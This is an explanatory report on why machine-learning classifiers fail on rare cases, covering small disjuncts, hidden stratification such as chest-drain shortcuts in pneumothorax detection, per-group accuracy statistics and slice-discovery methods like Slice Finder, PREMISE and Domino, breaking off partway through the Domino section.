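# Using interpretability to find and correct classifier errors on rare cases

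## What rare cases are and why classifiers get them wrong

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might sort chest X-rays by whether they show a collapsed lung, or card payments by whether they are fraudulent. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test cases it gets right. But a classifier with high accuracy can still fail on most members of a small group, such as patients whose disease looks unusual. Interpretability research develops ways to understand how a model arrives at its predictions, and one proposed use is to find and correct these failures.

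In this report, a rare case is an input of a kind that makes up a small share of the data. A group is a set of cases that share a describable property, such as "collapsed lung with no drain in the chest".

### How training weights small groups

Developers train a classifier on examples whose correct class they already know. A loss function turns each prediction into a number, which is low when the model gives the correct class a high probability and high when it does not. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the average of these numbers as small as possible, a procedure known as empirical risk minimisation. Suppose the n training examples fall into separate groups, and group g has n_g members with an average loss of L_g. Then:

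average loss = sum over all groups of (n_g / n) × L_g

Each group therefore counts toward the average loss in proportion to its size. In a hospital where 5% of patients have an unusual form of a disease, a parameter change that lowers the loss on the other 95% by 0.01 reduces the average loss even if it raises the loss on the 5% by 0.18.

A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still get most rare cases wrong. If it errs on 40 of 50 unusual patients and 10 of 950 ordinary ones, its accuracy is 95% overall but 20% on the unusual patients. Researchers therefore often also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

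Weighting is only part of the explanation. A large neural network can often fit every training example, so it can reach a low average loss without getting any of them wrong. The errors then appear on new cases. *Mining with Rarity*, a 2004 survey by Weiss, separates absolute from relative rarity. Cases are absolutely rare when there are few examples of them. One per cent of a thousand records is only ten examples, which may be too few to reveal a pattern. Cases are relatively rare when common cases far outnumber them. One per cent of ten million records is a hundred thousand examples, which is enough to learn from, but an algorithm that searches step by step for the most useful feature may still miss the pattern among so many common cases.

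Weiss adds two further difficulties. Wrong labels do more damage to rare cases, because a few of them barely shift the boundary around a common type but can wipe out a rare one: the algorithm has no way to tell two genuine exceptions from two clerical mistakes. Learning algorithms also have built-in preferences. When a decision-tree program meets a combination of features with no training examples behind it, it will usually predict the most frequent class. (One theory holds that a model can get some rare cases right only by memorising individual examples.)

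### Four kinds of rare case

Rare cases differ in how visible they are to the developer, and it helps to separate four kinds.

The most visible kind of rarity is a rare class. Weiss gives the example of a set of 937 satellite images, of which 41 contain oil slicks. A program that always answered "no slick" would be right on 95.6% of the images but would never find a slick. This kind of rarity can be seen from the class labels before training, but it still causes errors. Weiss cites a study of twenty-six data sets in which rules that predicted the rarer class were wrong two to three times as often as rules that predicted the more common class.

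An unlabelled subtype within a class is much harder to see. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) examined a deep network that detected hip fractures on X-rays almost perfectly. Its training labels distinguished only fracture from no fracture. A radiologist then sorted the 643 fractures in the data by type. The network found 98.1% of all fractures but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but about seven of the roughly twelve that the network missed.

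This comparison cannot prove that rarity caused the misses, since cervical fractures may be harder to see. The same researchers therefore ran a controlled test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in twenty broad classes, each made up of five subclasses. They trained a network on the broad classes alone, then removed three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data and trained it again. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell from 69% to 65%. Removing the same share of mountain pictures lowered accuracy by 19 points on mountains and 5 points on their broad class.

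Another kind of rare case is an unusual combination of common features. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) deliberately created one in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*. Enlarged hearts and side views are both common in chest X-rays, but the researchers arranged their training data so that side views made up only 2% of the images with an enlarged heart. The resulting classifiers did badly on that combination. The experiment illustrates the problem but can't be used to estimate how often it arises, because the researchers kept only training runs with an accuracy gap of at least ten points.

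Finally, a case may be unusual because it lacks a shortcut the model relies on. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label describes. Researchers also call it a spurious correlation or a Clever Hans feature, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. For that classifier, a picture of an ordinary horse without the tag is a rare case.

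Delzer and Bender attribute shortcuts to simplicity bias, the tendency of deep networks to rely on whichever predictive feature is easiest to fit. The few training examples without the shortcut do little to prevent this, because the network can fit them individually and use the shortcut for everything else. Test data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same correlation, so average accuracy stays high until the model is used on data where the correlation is weaker or absent.

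One patient can belong to several of these kinds. Classifiers also don't always do worse on rarer cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also trained a network to tell normal from abnormal X-rays of bones and joints, and measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen abnormal image higher than a randomly chosen normal one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Metal implants made up 11% of the abnormal images, and the network scored 0.98 on them. Degenerative joint disease made up 43%, and there it scored 0.76. Metal stands out on an X-ray, whereas worn joints are subtle and the original labels had missed many of them. A separate term, error slice, is therefore useful for a group on which the classifier errs clearly more often than on the rest of the data. Many error slices are rare, but a developer has to measure the errors to know which groups they are.

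### Small disjuncts

Research on decision trees and rule lists first described the problem, in 1989 according to the chronology in Fordham University's *Small Disjuncts*. Programs of that period expressed a classifier as a set of rules joined by "or", so a case belonged to the class if it satisfied any of them. Each rule in such a set is called a disjunct. Holte, Acker and Porter (1989), in *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts*, defined a small disjunct as one that correctly classifies few training examples, and found that many small disjuncts had high error rates. They suspected that the cause was most programs' built-in preference for the most general rule that fits the examples. That preference suits rules that cover many examples but makes small disjuncts too broad. Changing it only partly helped, and they left the problem open.

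In *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*, Weiss extended Holte and colleagues' study from two data sets to thirty, using the decision-tree program C4.5 and the rule-learning program Ripper. One of the data sets, Vote, holds 435 congressional voting records. C4.5 built a tree with fifty rules for it and misclassified 6.9% of the test records. Rules that had correctly classified four or fewer training examples accounted for 5.1% of the correct test predictions and 73% of the errors. The largest rule covered 23% of the training examples and made no errors on the test records.

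Weiss devised a measure called error concentration to compare data sets. He adds the rules one at a time, from smallest to largest, and plots the share of all errors reached so far against the share of all correct predictions. Evenly spread errors give a diagonal line. Error concentration is the fraction of the area above the diagonal that lies under the plotted curve. It is +1 if all the errors come from the smallest rules and −1 if they all come from the largest.

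| Data set (C4.5, no pruning) | Error rate | Share of errors from the smallest rules that supply 10% of correct predictions | Error concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| kr-vs-kp (chess endgames) | 0.3% | 75.0% | 0.874 |
| Vote | 6.9% | 73.0% | 0.848 |
| adult | 16.3% | 28.7% | 0.424 |
| market2 | 46.3% | 10.3% | 0.040 |

Error concentration averaged 0.47 for C4.5 and 0.45 for Ripper over the thirty data sets, with wide variation. Every classifier with an error rate below 12% had an error concentration above 0.5, so errors were most concentrated in the classifiers with the lowest error rates. Weiss suggests that easy problems consist largely of a few very general cases, which the large rules classify almost without mistakes, so the remaining errors fall mostly in the small rules.

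Weiss obtained these figures without pruning, the usual step of deleting rules that seem to have too little support. Pruning cut the error rate on Vote to 5.3% and the error concentration to 0.71, so the effect was weaker but still present. Small disjuncts are also part of the classifier and need not match rare cases in the world. Some small rules capture a genuine rare case and others capture noise. According to *Learning with Rare Cases and Small Disjuncts*, where rare cases exist, wrong labels, noisy or missing features and small training sets can all make small disjuncts more error-prone than large ones. Weiss notes in the 2004 survey that a program has too little data to tell good small rules from bad, and that deleting all of them raises the overall error rate.

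### Hidden stratification and the chest drain

A deep network has no list of rules to sort by size, so its weak spots are harder to find. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for cases where a class contains unlabelled subsets on which a model may perform very differently. Their main example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is plainly visible on an X-ray.

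One network was trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the images it had misclassified and noticed that pneumothoraces without a drain were common among the misses. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was present, and about 80% had one.

The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Its precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. Even when the threshold was low enough to flag half of the people without a pneumothorax, the network missed 15% of the undrained cases, compared with 1% of the drained ones. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and treated, so a screening tool is supposed to find the patients without one, who are still in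 danger.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that untreated pneumothoraces are often small and that radiologists miss them too, which may explain part of that gap. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the labels are also a weakness, because they came from the text of radiology reports without a check of each image, and some positive labels belong to images taken after treatment.

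Later work has addressed both doubts. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) used a different collection, in which each pneumothorax was outlined, and looked only at the smallest quarter by volume. They tested eight foundation models, large networks that other developers adapt to their own tasks. In one test they left each network unchanged and trained only a simple final layer on its embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent images internally. The best model detected 96.7% of the small pneumothoraces when a tube was present. Without a tube, none of the eight did better than guessing. Retraining the whole network helped, but the two improved models that Li and colleagues highlight still detected only 72.0% and 58.6% of the cases without a tube.

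Another result from that study makes the shortcut the likelier explanation. Li and colleagues also had models outline the collapsed area, a task in which detecting a tube doesn't help. Their best model for this task scored poorly on small pneumothoraces with or without a tube, but slightly better on those without one (an overlap score of 0.308, against 0.248 with a tube). If the collapse were easier to see in patients with tubes, the model should have scored higher on those patients.

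The size of the gap varies between models. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, compared six models that learn from X-rays paired with text, and five did better on images with drains. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had an AUC of 0.45 for pneumothorax on another data set, which is no better than guessing, so its lack of a gap is not reassuring. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained a new final layer for MedCLIP, one of the other five, and measured an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller difference than the one from 2020. The true size of the difference is uncertain, because they also examined five images by eye and found drains in three that an automatic tool had marked as having none.

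*Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reports one clear counterexample, a commercial model trained on labels for 124 separate findings, including chest drains. Its AUC for an ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981, and its performance on patients without a drain was not meaningfully worse. Training the model to report drains and pneumothoraces separately probably made it less likely to confuse them, but the study had no version without the extra labels for comparison. Some of the researchers also worked for the vendor, the test data came from the same population as the training data, and only 65 ordinary pneumothoraces lacked a drain.

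A shortcut can look like a different problem. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax classifiers performed unequally on men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) traced much of this gap to chest drains, which were not equally common in the two sexes. Once the researchers balanced the data by drain, they no longer found a significant difference in performance.

### Three forms of interpretability, and two claims about them

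Interpretability here covers three kinds of tool. One is the interpretable model, whose computation a person can read. In a small decision tree, a reader can follow the yes-or-no questions that led to a prediction and count the training examples behind the final answer, which makes it possible to spot a small disjunct. An additive model scores each feature separately and sums the scores, so a reader can inspect each feature's contribution.

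Most modern image classifiers are black boxes, meaning that a person cannot follow their computation directly. Researchers therefore use post-hoc explanations, in which a separate method accounts for a prediction after the model is trained. An attribution map scores how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. On a chest X-ray, high scores along the drain would suggest a shortcut. A counterfactual explanation shows a slightly altered input that would have changed the prediction. Because these explanations are separate from the model, they can be wrong about it. A small decision tree avoids this risk because a person can follow its rules directly.

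The remaining tool is a readable description of where a model fails. Liu and colleagues grouped a classifier's errors and looked for words that were unusually common in the accompanying reports and scan records. For a pneumothorax classifier they had trained with a built-in shortcut, the words included "tube" and "line". For the enlarged hearts, the top word was "lateral", meaning a side view. People can use such a description to see which patients to worry about, but it doesn't explain how the model computes its answer.

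Two claims about these tools need to be examined separately: that people who can see how a model works can find its failures on rare cases, and that finding those failures leads to fewer errors. The chest drain example is a reason to be cautious about both. The radiologist discovered the problem by looking at misclassified X-rays, without any explanation of the network, so an interpretability method has to be compared with that simpler procedure. And five years after Oakden-Rayner and colleagues published the finding, Li and colleagues still found the same failure in eight newer models.

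## Measuring accuracy on rare cases

Testing whether an interpretability method reduces errors on rare cases first requires counting those errors. This takes test cases whose correct class is known, group labels (annotations of which group each case belongs to) and a measure that is sensitive to changes in accuracy on a small group, but it doesn't take an explanation of the model.

### Accuracy by group

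Suppose a test set has G groups, and the classifier gets c_g of the n_g cases in group g right. Then:

accuracy on group g = c_g / n_g

overall accuracy = (sum of all c_g) / (sum of all n_g)

average group accuracy = (sum of the G group accuracies) / G

worst-group accuracy = the lowest of the G group accuracies

A test set of 10,000 cases might include 100 from a rare group. If a classifier is right on 96% of the 9,900 common cases and 60% of the 100 rare ones, it gets 9,504 + 60 = 9,564 cases right, an overall accuracy of 95.64%. Correcting all 40 errors on rare cases would raise overall accuracy by only 0.4 points, the same as correcting any 40 of the 396 errors on common cases.

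| | Overall accuracy | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 95.64% | 78.0% | 60% |
| All 40 rare errors corrected | 96.04% | 98.0% | 96% |
| 40 common errors corrected instead | 96.04% | 78.2% | 60% |

Overall accuracy is still the right measure of how many errors to expect in total, provided the test cases resemble those the classifier will be used on. Average group accuracy is a poor guide to that total because it gives 100 rare cases the same weight as 9,900 common ones. It can also rise while the weakest group gets worse, as in one of Delzer and Bender's tests, where the average rose from 72.7% to 73.1% while the worst group fell from 38.2% to 35.8%. Worst-group accuracy ignores every group but one. It also depends on how finely the developers divide the data, since splitting a group can reduce the lowest accuracy but never raise it.

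Even accuracy on a single group can mislead if most of its members belong to one class. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a classifier that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. Its accuracy was 95% on images that showed a pneumothorax, compared with 87% on the whole test set. But it detected only 39% of the enlarged hearts in that group, and nearly all of its correct answers were for hearts of normal size.

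Accuracy can also differ between groups because a disease is more common in some than in others. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, found that a skin-cancer classifier's accuracy differed significantly between groups of patients, apparently for this reason. They found no significant differences in AUC, which doesn't depend on how common the disease is. But AUC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, and a classifier in use has only one, so groups with similar AUCs can still have different error rates. In a second test, on chest X-rays, the rate at which a classifier wrongly reported "no finding" differed significantly between racial groups even though its AUC did not.

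### Recall and precision for a rare class

When the rare cases form a class of their own, two other measures are more informative:

recall = rare cases flagged / all rare cases

precision = rare cases flagged / all cases flagged

Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the accuracy on the rare class. Suppose 100 of 10,000 card payments are fraudulent, and a classifier flags 90 of them along with 495 legitimate payments. Its recall is 90%, and its precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is 90/585, or about 15%. Its accuracy is 94.95%, which is lower than the 99% a bank would get by approving every payment. Neither recall nor precision is enough alone, because a classifier can get perfect recall by flagging every payment or perfect precision by flagging only the most obvious fraud.

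Precision also changes with the share of rare cases in the test set. If half of the 10,000 payments were fraudulent, the same classifier would flag 4,500 frauds and 250 legitimate payments, and its precision would be 95%. Sutariya and Petersen therefore warn against comparing groups by precision-recall curves, or by scores derived from them, when the groups contain different shares of positive cases. In the chest drain study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, part of the difference in precision may arise because pneumothoraces with a drain were more common in the test set. This would not affect the difference in AUC.

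A classifier can often gain accuracy on a rare class by flagging more cases, but this also produces more false alarms. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms and found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision. A developer who reports only worst-group accuracy could present this trade-off as a pure improvement.

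### Uncertainty in small groups

An accuracy measured on a few cases is only a rough estimate of the accuracy on all cases of that kind. Statisticians express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a proportion p measured on n cases, the Wilson interval is:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

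With 60 of 100 rare cases correct, the interval runs from about 50% to 69%. With 6 of 10 correct, it runs from about 31% to 83%, so the classifier could be worse than a coin toss on these cases or nearly as accurate as it is on many common ones. For recall, n is the number of positive cases in the group, which may be far smaller than the group. In Bissoto and colleagues' study, the group with a pneumothorax had 1,696 images, but its recall was 39% plus or minus 25 points, about the margin that a dozen positive cases would give.

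A simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down when a group has no observed errors, because it gives an interval of zero width. The rule of three covers this case. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − e)^n. That chance falls to 5% when e is about 3/n, so 3/n serves as a 95% upper limit on the error rate. A classifier that makes no errors on 100 rare cases could still have an error rate of 3%. After ten cases without an error, the limit is about 30%. (The approximation is slightly high for so few cases, and the exact limit is 26%.)

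All these formulas assume independent cases, so ten scans of one patient should not count as ten patients. Approximations that work for large groups can also give intervals that are too narrow for small ones. In simulations for *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two models' AUCs contained the true difference 91.4% of the time with 10 cases and 95.6% of the time with 200. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports a similar shortfall for intervals based on a separate variance estimate for each group. Pooling the variance across groups largely removed the shortfall.

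Measured worst-group accuracy is also usually too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy numbers. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80% on each of ten groups, its measured worst-group accuracy will average about 59% with ten test cases per group and about 78% with a thousand. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that sampling noise also inflates many common measures of the gaps between groups. The measured variance between groups, for example, is on average the true variance plus the average sampling variance, which is large when groups are small. On a standard set of census income records, the usual measures indicated significant differences between groups, but these were no longer significant after Lum and colleagues corrected for sampling noise.

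The noise can also change which group looks worst. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) calculates an optimistic and a pessimistic bound for each group's accuracy, m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n), where m is the measured accuracy and n is the number of cases, and compares the groups on each bound to find the lowest. Suppose group A has 6 of 10 cases correct and group B has 65 of 100. A has the lower pessimistic bound (35%, against 57% for B), so A might be doing worse. B has the lower optimistic bound (73%, against 85% for A), so there is stronger evidence that its accuracy is low. A developer who wants to avoid missing a failure should collect more cases from A, while one who needs firm evidence before changing the classifier should start with B.

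### Choosing a model with few rare cases

Developers usually train many versions of a classifier and keep the one that scores best on a validation set, which consists of cases held back from training. If the validation set has only two cases from a rare group, the measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose one model has a true accuracy of 60% on rare cases and another has 80%, and their errors are independent. On two cases, the worse model will score at least as well as the better one 54% of the time. On a hundred cases, this would happen about once in a thousand comparisons.

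Trying more versions makes the problem worse. Among twenty independent models that are each right on 60% of rare cases, at least one will almost certainly get both validation cases right. The developer would then select a model that scores 100% on those two cases but is no better than the rest.

Choosing by overall accuracy doesn't avoid the difficulty of measuring accuracy on rare cases. Delzer and Bender's 2026 comparison of correction methods had two validation cases in each rare group. An uncorrected network for detecting cancer in tissue images made only two errors on 200 validation images, but those two images made up one entire rare group. On a test set with four equal groups, the network's accuracy was 55.3%.

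Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class worked surprisingly well, even without group labels. Worst-class accuracy requires only class labels, and a class usually has more validation cases than a rare group within it. But the measure can't distinguish two models that differ only on a small subtype.

### Getting more rare test cases

The most direct remedy is to collect more rare cases on purpose. To measure an accuracy of about 60% to within 5 percentage points, a developer needs roughly 370 cases. If the group makes up 1% of patients, the developer would have to sample about 37,000 patients at random. Sutariya and Petersen instead sampled up to 35 positive cases for each of eleven chest X-ray labels in each of five racial groups, which gave a test set of 1,757 images. The collection they drew from had 41,168 images, but fewer than 35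 positive cases for some combinations of label and racial group.

A test set of this kind doesn't have the natural mix of cases, so its overall accuracy and precision don't carry over to ordinary use. If the worked example had 500 rare and 500 common cases, the raw accuracy would be 78%. Weighting each group by its real share gives the correct figure, 0.99 × 96% + 0.01 × 60% = 95.64%. Weighting can't correct for bias in where the cases came from. Rare cases from a specialist clinic may be more severe than those in a general hospital, or come from a different scanner. And if the cases come from the developer's existing data, every rare case moved into the test set can no longer be used for training.

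Oversampling with reweighting means drawing rare cases at a higher rate than common ones, then giving them less weight in the overall result. It works well when a large pool contains many different rare cases. If the pool contains only ten, the developer can only repeat them. Suppose the classifier gets 6 of the 10 right. Including each case ten times turns this into 60 of 100, and the Wilson interval shrinks from 31–83% to 50–69% without any new information. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) notes that giving extra weight to a few real cases also leaves the estimate as noisy as before.

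Van Breugel and colleagues instead trained a generative model on the real test set, used it to produce many synthetic cases from the small group, and ran the classifier on those. For groups defined by two features together, this reduced the average error in estimated performance by about two fifths compared with using the real test cases alone. The generator adds no new observations. It applies relationships learned from the whole data set to the small group, which helps only if the group follows those relationships, and a disease that looks unusual may not. The researchers also caution that the method can fail when there are only a handful of real cases.

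*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) tested synthetic chest scans against a large set of real ones, using a COVID-19 classifier. The classifier was scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and accounts for both false positives and false negatives. For groups with fewer than 1,500 scan slices in a small real test set, estimates of this score from synthetic scans were off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.183 for estimates from the real slices. For larger groups, the real slices did better, with an error of 0.070 compared with 0.178 for the synthetic scans.

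Several details weaken this result. The small test set had about ninety slices per patient, so 1,500 slices may represent fewer than twenty people. The researchers had also trained the generator on many of the scans in the large reference set, which probably made the synthetic scans agree with it more closely. A separate classifier, used to check the patients' apparent ages, identified the intended age group in at most 37% of the synthetic scans, compared with 20% for guessing among the five groups. Synthetic scans meant to show patients under 20 may therefore not look like scans of people that young.

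Another option is to estimate a small group's performance with a statistical model of the classifier's scores that also uses data from other groups. *Model-based metrics* (2021) reports larger gains from this approach in smaller groups. Like synthetic data, the approach is least reliable when a rare group behaves unlike the others.

### Groups nobody has named

Someone has to identify a group before any of these group measures can be calculated. A classifier with an overall accuracy of 95.64% could be wrong on every member of a group that makes up 4.36% of cases or less. Even familiar groups often go unmeasured. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of medical AI devices approved in the United States, in which fewer than 19% reported on age groups and fewer than 4% on race or ethnicity.

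Records of age, sex and scan type may also miss the groups that matter most. Bissoto and colleagues used an unusually well-documented collection of 223,228 chest X-rays and first divided the test images by recorded features. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 95% across these groups, and recall from 39% to 60%. When they let a clustering program form fifteen groups instead, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%, and recall from 10% to 98%. The group with the lowest recall included many men with a high body mass index.

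Some of that wider range comes from the method. The program formed groups partly from the classifier's predictions, and a group of mostly positive predictions will have high recall and many false alarms almost by definition. The group with 61% accuracy was of this kind, and Bissoto and colleagues found no recorded feature of the patients or images that explained it.

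## Finding groups of errors by search and clustering

Slice discovery is the automatic search for error slices when nobody has labelled the groups in advance. It starts from a trained classifier and a set of labelled cases that played no part in the training. It returns a list of rules, each of which picks out a group of cases. A useful rule meets two conditions:

- error rate in the group > error rate on all the cases + ε
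- a person can say what the members of the group have in common

The developer chooses the margin ε, for example ten percentage points. Researchers call the second condition coherence. Without it the task would be trivial, because the set of all misclassified cases has an error rate of 100%.

The cases must be held out from training because deep networks fit their training data almost perfectly, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) points out. The few errors they still make on that data reveal little about errors on new cases. A search that tries thousands of groups will also find some that look bad by chance, so the developer should measure each discovered group's error rate again on a second held-out set that the search did not use.

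### Searching tables

In a table of records, a group can be a combination of feature values, such as "country = Germany and age = 20–29". A table with many features has far too many combinations to check by hand. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, described a program called Slice Finder that searches them in order, from simple to complex. For each group it computes two numbers:

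effect size = √2 × (L₁ − L₂) / √(V₁ + V₂)

t = (L₁ − L₂) / √(V₁/n₁ + V₂/n₂)

Here L₁ is the average loss in the group, V₁ is the variance of the loss and n₁ is the number of cases, while L₂, V₂ and n₂ are the same quantities for everyone outside the group. The effect size measures how large the gap is compared with the ordinary spread of losses. The t statistic (from Welch's t-test) also takes the number of cases into account, and a high value means that chance is an unlikely explanation. The search then runs as follows:

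1. Cut numeric features into ranges, and list every group that a single condition defines.
2. Compute the effect size of each group, and set aside those that reach a threshold T.
3. Test these for statistical significance, starting with the largest group, and report the ones that pass.
4. Add one more condition to each of the remaining groups, leave out any new group that lies inside one already reported, and go back to step 2.

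The search ends when it has found as many groups as the user requested or has no combinations left.

Suppose a classifier makes 72 errors on 1,000 held-out chest X-rays. If the loss is simply 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the calculation might look like this:

| Group | Cases | Errors | Error rate in the group | Error rate outside it | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side view | 400 | 42 | 10.5% | 5.0% | 0.21 |
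| Enlarged heart | 200 | 32 | 16.0% | 5.0% | 0.36 |
| Side view and enlarged heart | 40 | 24 | 60.0% | 5.0% | 1.45 |

With T = 0.4, neither single condition qualifies, so the search combines them and finds the 40 patients on whom the classifier is usually wrong. The t statistic for this group is 7.1, far higher than chance would produce. With T = 0.3, the search reports "enlarged heart" and never examines the combination. The developer learns that the classifier is wrong on 16% of 200 patients, but not that three quarters of those errors fall on 40 of them.

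Chung and colleagues built in this preference for large, simple groups because such groups matter most for overall accuracy, but it is a drawback for rare cases. They ran Slice Finder on a classifier that used about 30,000 census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The first group it returned was married people, with 14,065 records. The roughly 400 people with doctorates had an average loss of 0.56, compared with 0.35 overall, but their effect size was only 0.33. The search also stayed fairly accurate on a sample of 1/128 of the records, or about 234 people. But one of the smaller groups found by the full search had 94 people, and such a sample would on average include less than one of them.

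Testing many groups produces false alarms. If no group is truly worse than the rest, eight independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 34% chance of flagging at least one. Slice Finder limits this with α-investing, which sets an allowance for the risk of false alarms. Each test uses some of the allowance, and each significant result adds to it. Slice Finder uses the whole allowance on each test in turn because it assumes that the large groups it tests first are the most likely to be truly worse. A single test without a significant result can therefore use up the allowance before smaller groups are tested.

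Chung and colleagues tested a quicker alternative, a decision tree trained to separate errors from correct predictions. But a tree divides the data into groups that don't overlap, so when two error slices share members, it can find only one of them. Some of the groups it returned from the census records had only five or seven people.

### Searching text

In text, each word can serve as a yes-or-no feature, which gives thousands of features instead of a few dozen. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method for this setting called PREMISE, which looks for words, or combinations of words, that are unusually common in misclassified sentences. For example, if a program that answers questions about pictures often fails on questions containing both "how" and "many", it may be unable to count.

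PREMISE chooses among possible patterns by the minimum description length principle, which prefers the explanation that allows the shortest encoding of the data. Suppose a word occurs in m of N sentences. Stating which sentences they are takes log₂ C(N, m) bits, where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from N. If the recipient already knows which sentences the classifier got wrong, the sender can instead encode the two sets separately:

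cost = log₂ C(N_wrong, m_wrong) + log₂ C(N_right, m_right)

Suppose the program answered 100 of 1,000 questions wrongly. The word "left" occurs in 40 questions, 30 of them among the wrong answers. Encoding which questions contain "left" takes 238 bits if errors are ignored, but 85 + 76 = 161 bits if the wrongly and correctly answered questions are encoded separately, a saving of 77. The word "picture" also occurs in 40 questions, but only 4 of them are among the wrong answers, the same 10% as overall, and separate encoding saves about 2 bits. Adding a word to the list of patterns takes at least the 10 bits or so needed to specify one word out of a thousand, so only "left" saves enough to be added.

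PREMISE starts with an empty list of patterns. At each step, it tests adding a single word or a pair, extending an existing pattern by a word, or merging two patterns. It discards candidates whose link with the errors could easily be chance (those with p of 0.01 or more on Fisher's exact test), adds the remaining candidate that saves the most bits, and stops when none saves any. It can also treat related words such as "color" and "colour" as alternatives within one pattern. Redundant patterns waste bits, so the final list is short. Several rival methods that Hedderich and colleagues tested returned hundreds or thousands of patterns, many of which repeated the same cause.

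Some of the patterns exposed faults in the data. Hedderich and colleagues ran a model that finds names in text on a different collection from the one it was trained on. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.93 to 0.61. PREMISE returned 190 patterns. One group, including "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel", came from Bible passages in which nobody had labelled the names. Others, such as "Wall Street", marked phrases that are labelled differently in the two collections.

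To test whether the patterns could also help correct the model's errors, the researchers picked five training sentences for each of the 50 strongest patterns and trained the model further on these 250 sentences. The F1 score rose to 0.67, compared with 0.62 after further training on randomly chosen sentences. Part of the gain probably came from learning the second collection's labelling rules rather than from getting better at recognising difficult names.

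### Clustering images with Domino

Images have no ready-made features to combine, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and the dataset may not record details such as whether an X-ray shows a chest drain. Slice discovery for images therefore usually starts from embeddings, which represent similar images with similar numbers, and looks for clusters with many errors. The best-known method of this kind is *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which has three steps.

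Domino first embeds the held-out images with a network that handles both images and text. For everyday photographs, it uses CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. For medical images, it needs a network trained on scans and their reports.

The second step fits a mixture model, a statistical model that treats the data as a blend of several clusters. An ordinary mixture model would group images by appearance alone. Domino's clusters must also be consistent in their true labels and in the classifier's predictions. It chooses them to maximise:

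log-likelihood = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

The outer sum runs over the images and the inner one over the clusters. P(Sⱼ) is the share of images in cluster j. P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) measures how well the embedding of image i fits the cluster, assuming that the cluster's embeddings follow a normal distribution. P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) is the share of the cluster with the same true label as image i, and P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ) is the share with the same predicted label. Expectation-maximisation fits the model by alternating between assigning images to clusters according to how well they fit and recalculating each cluster's centre, spread and label shares.

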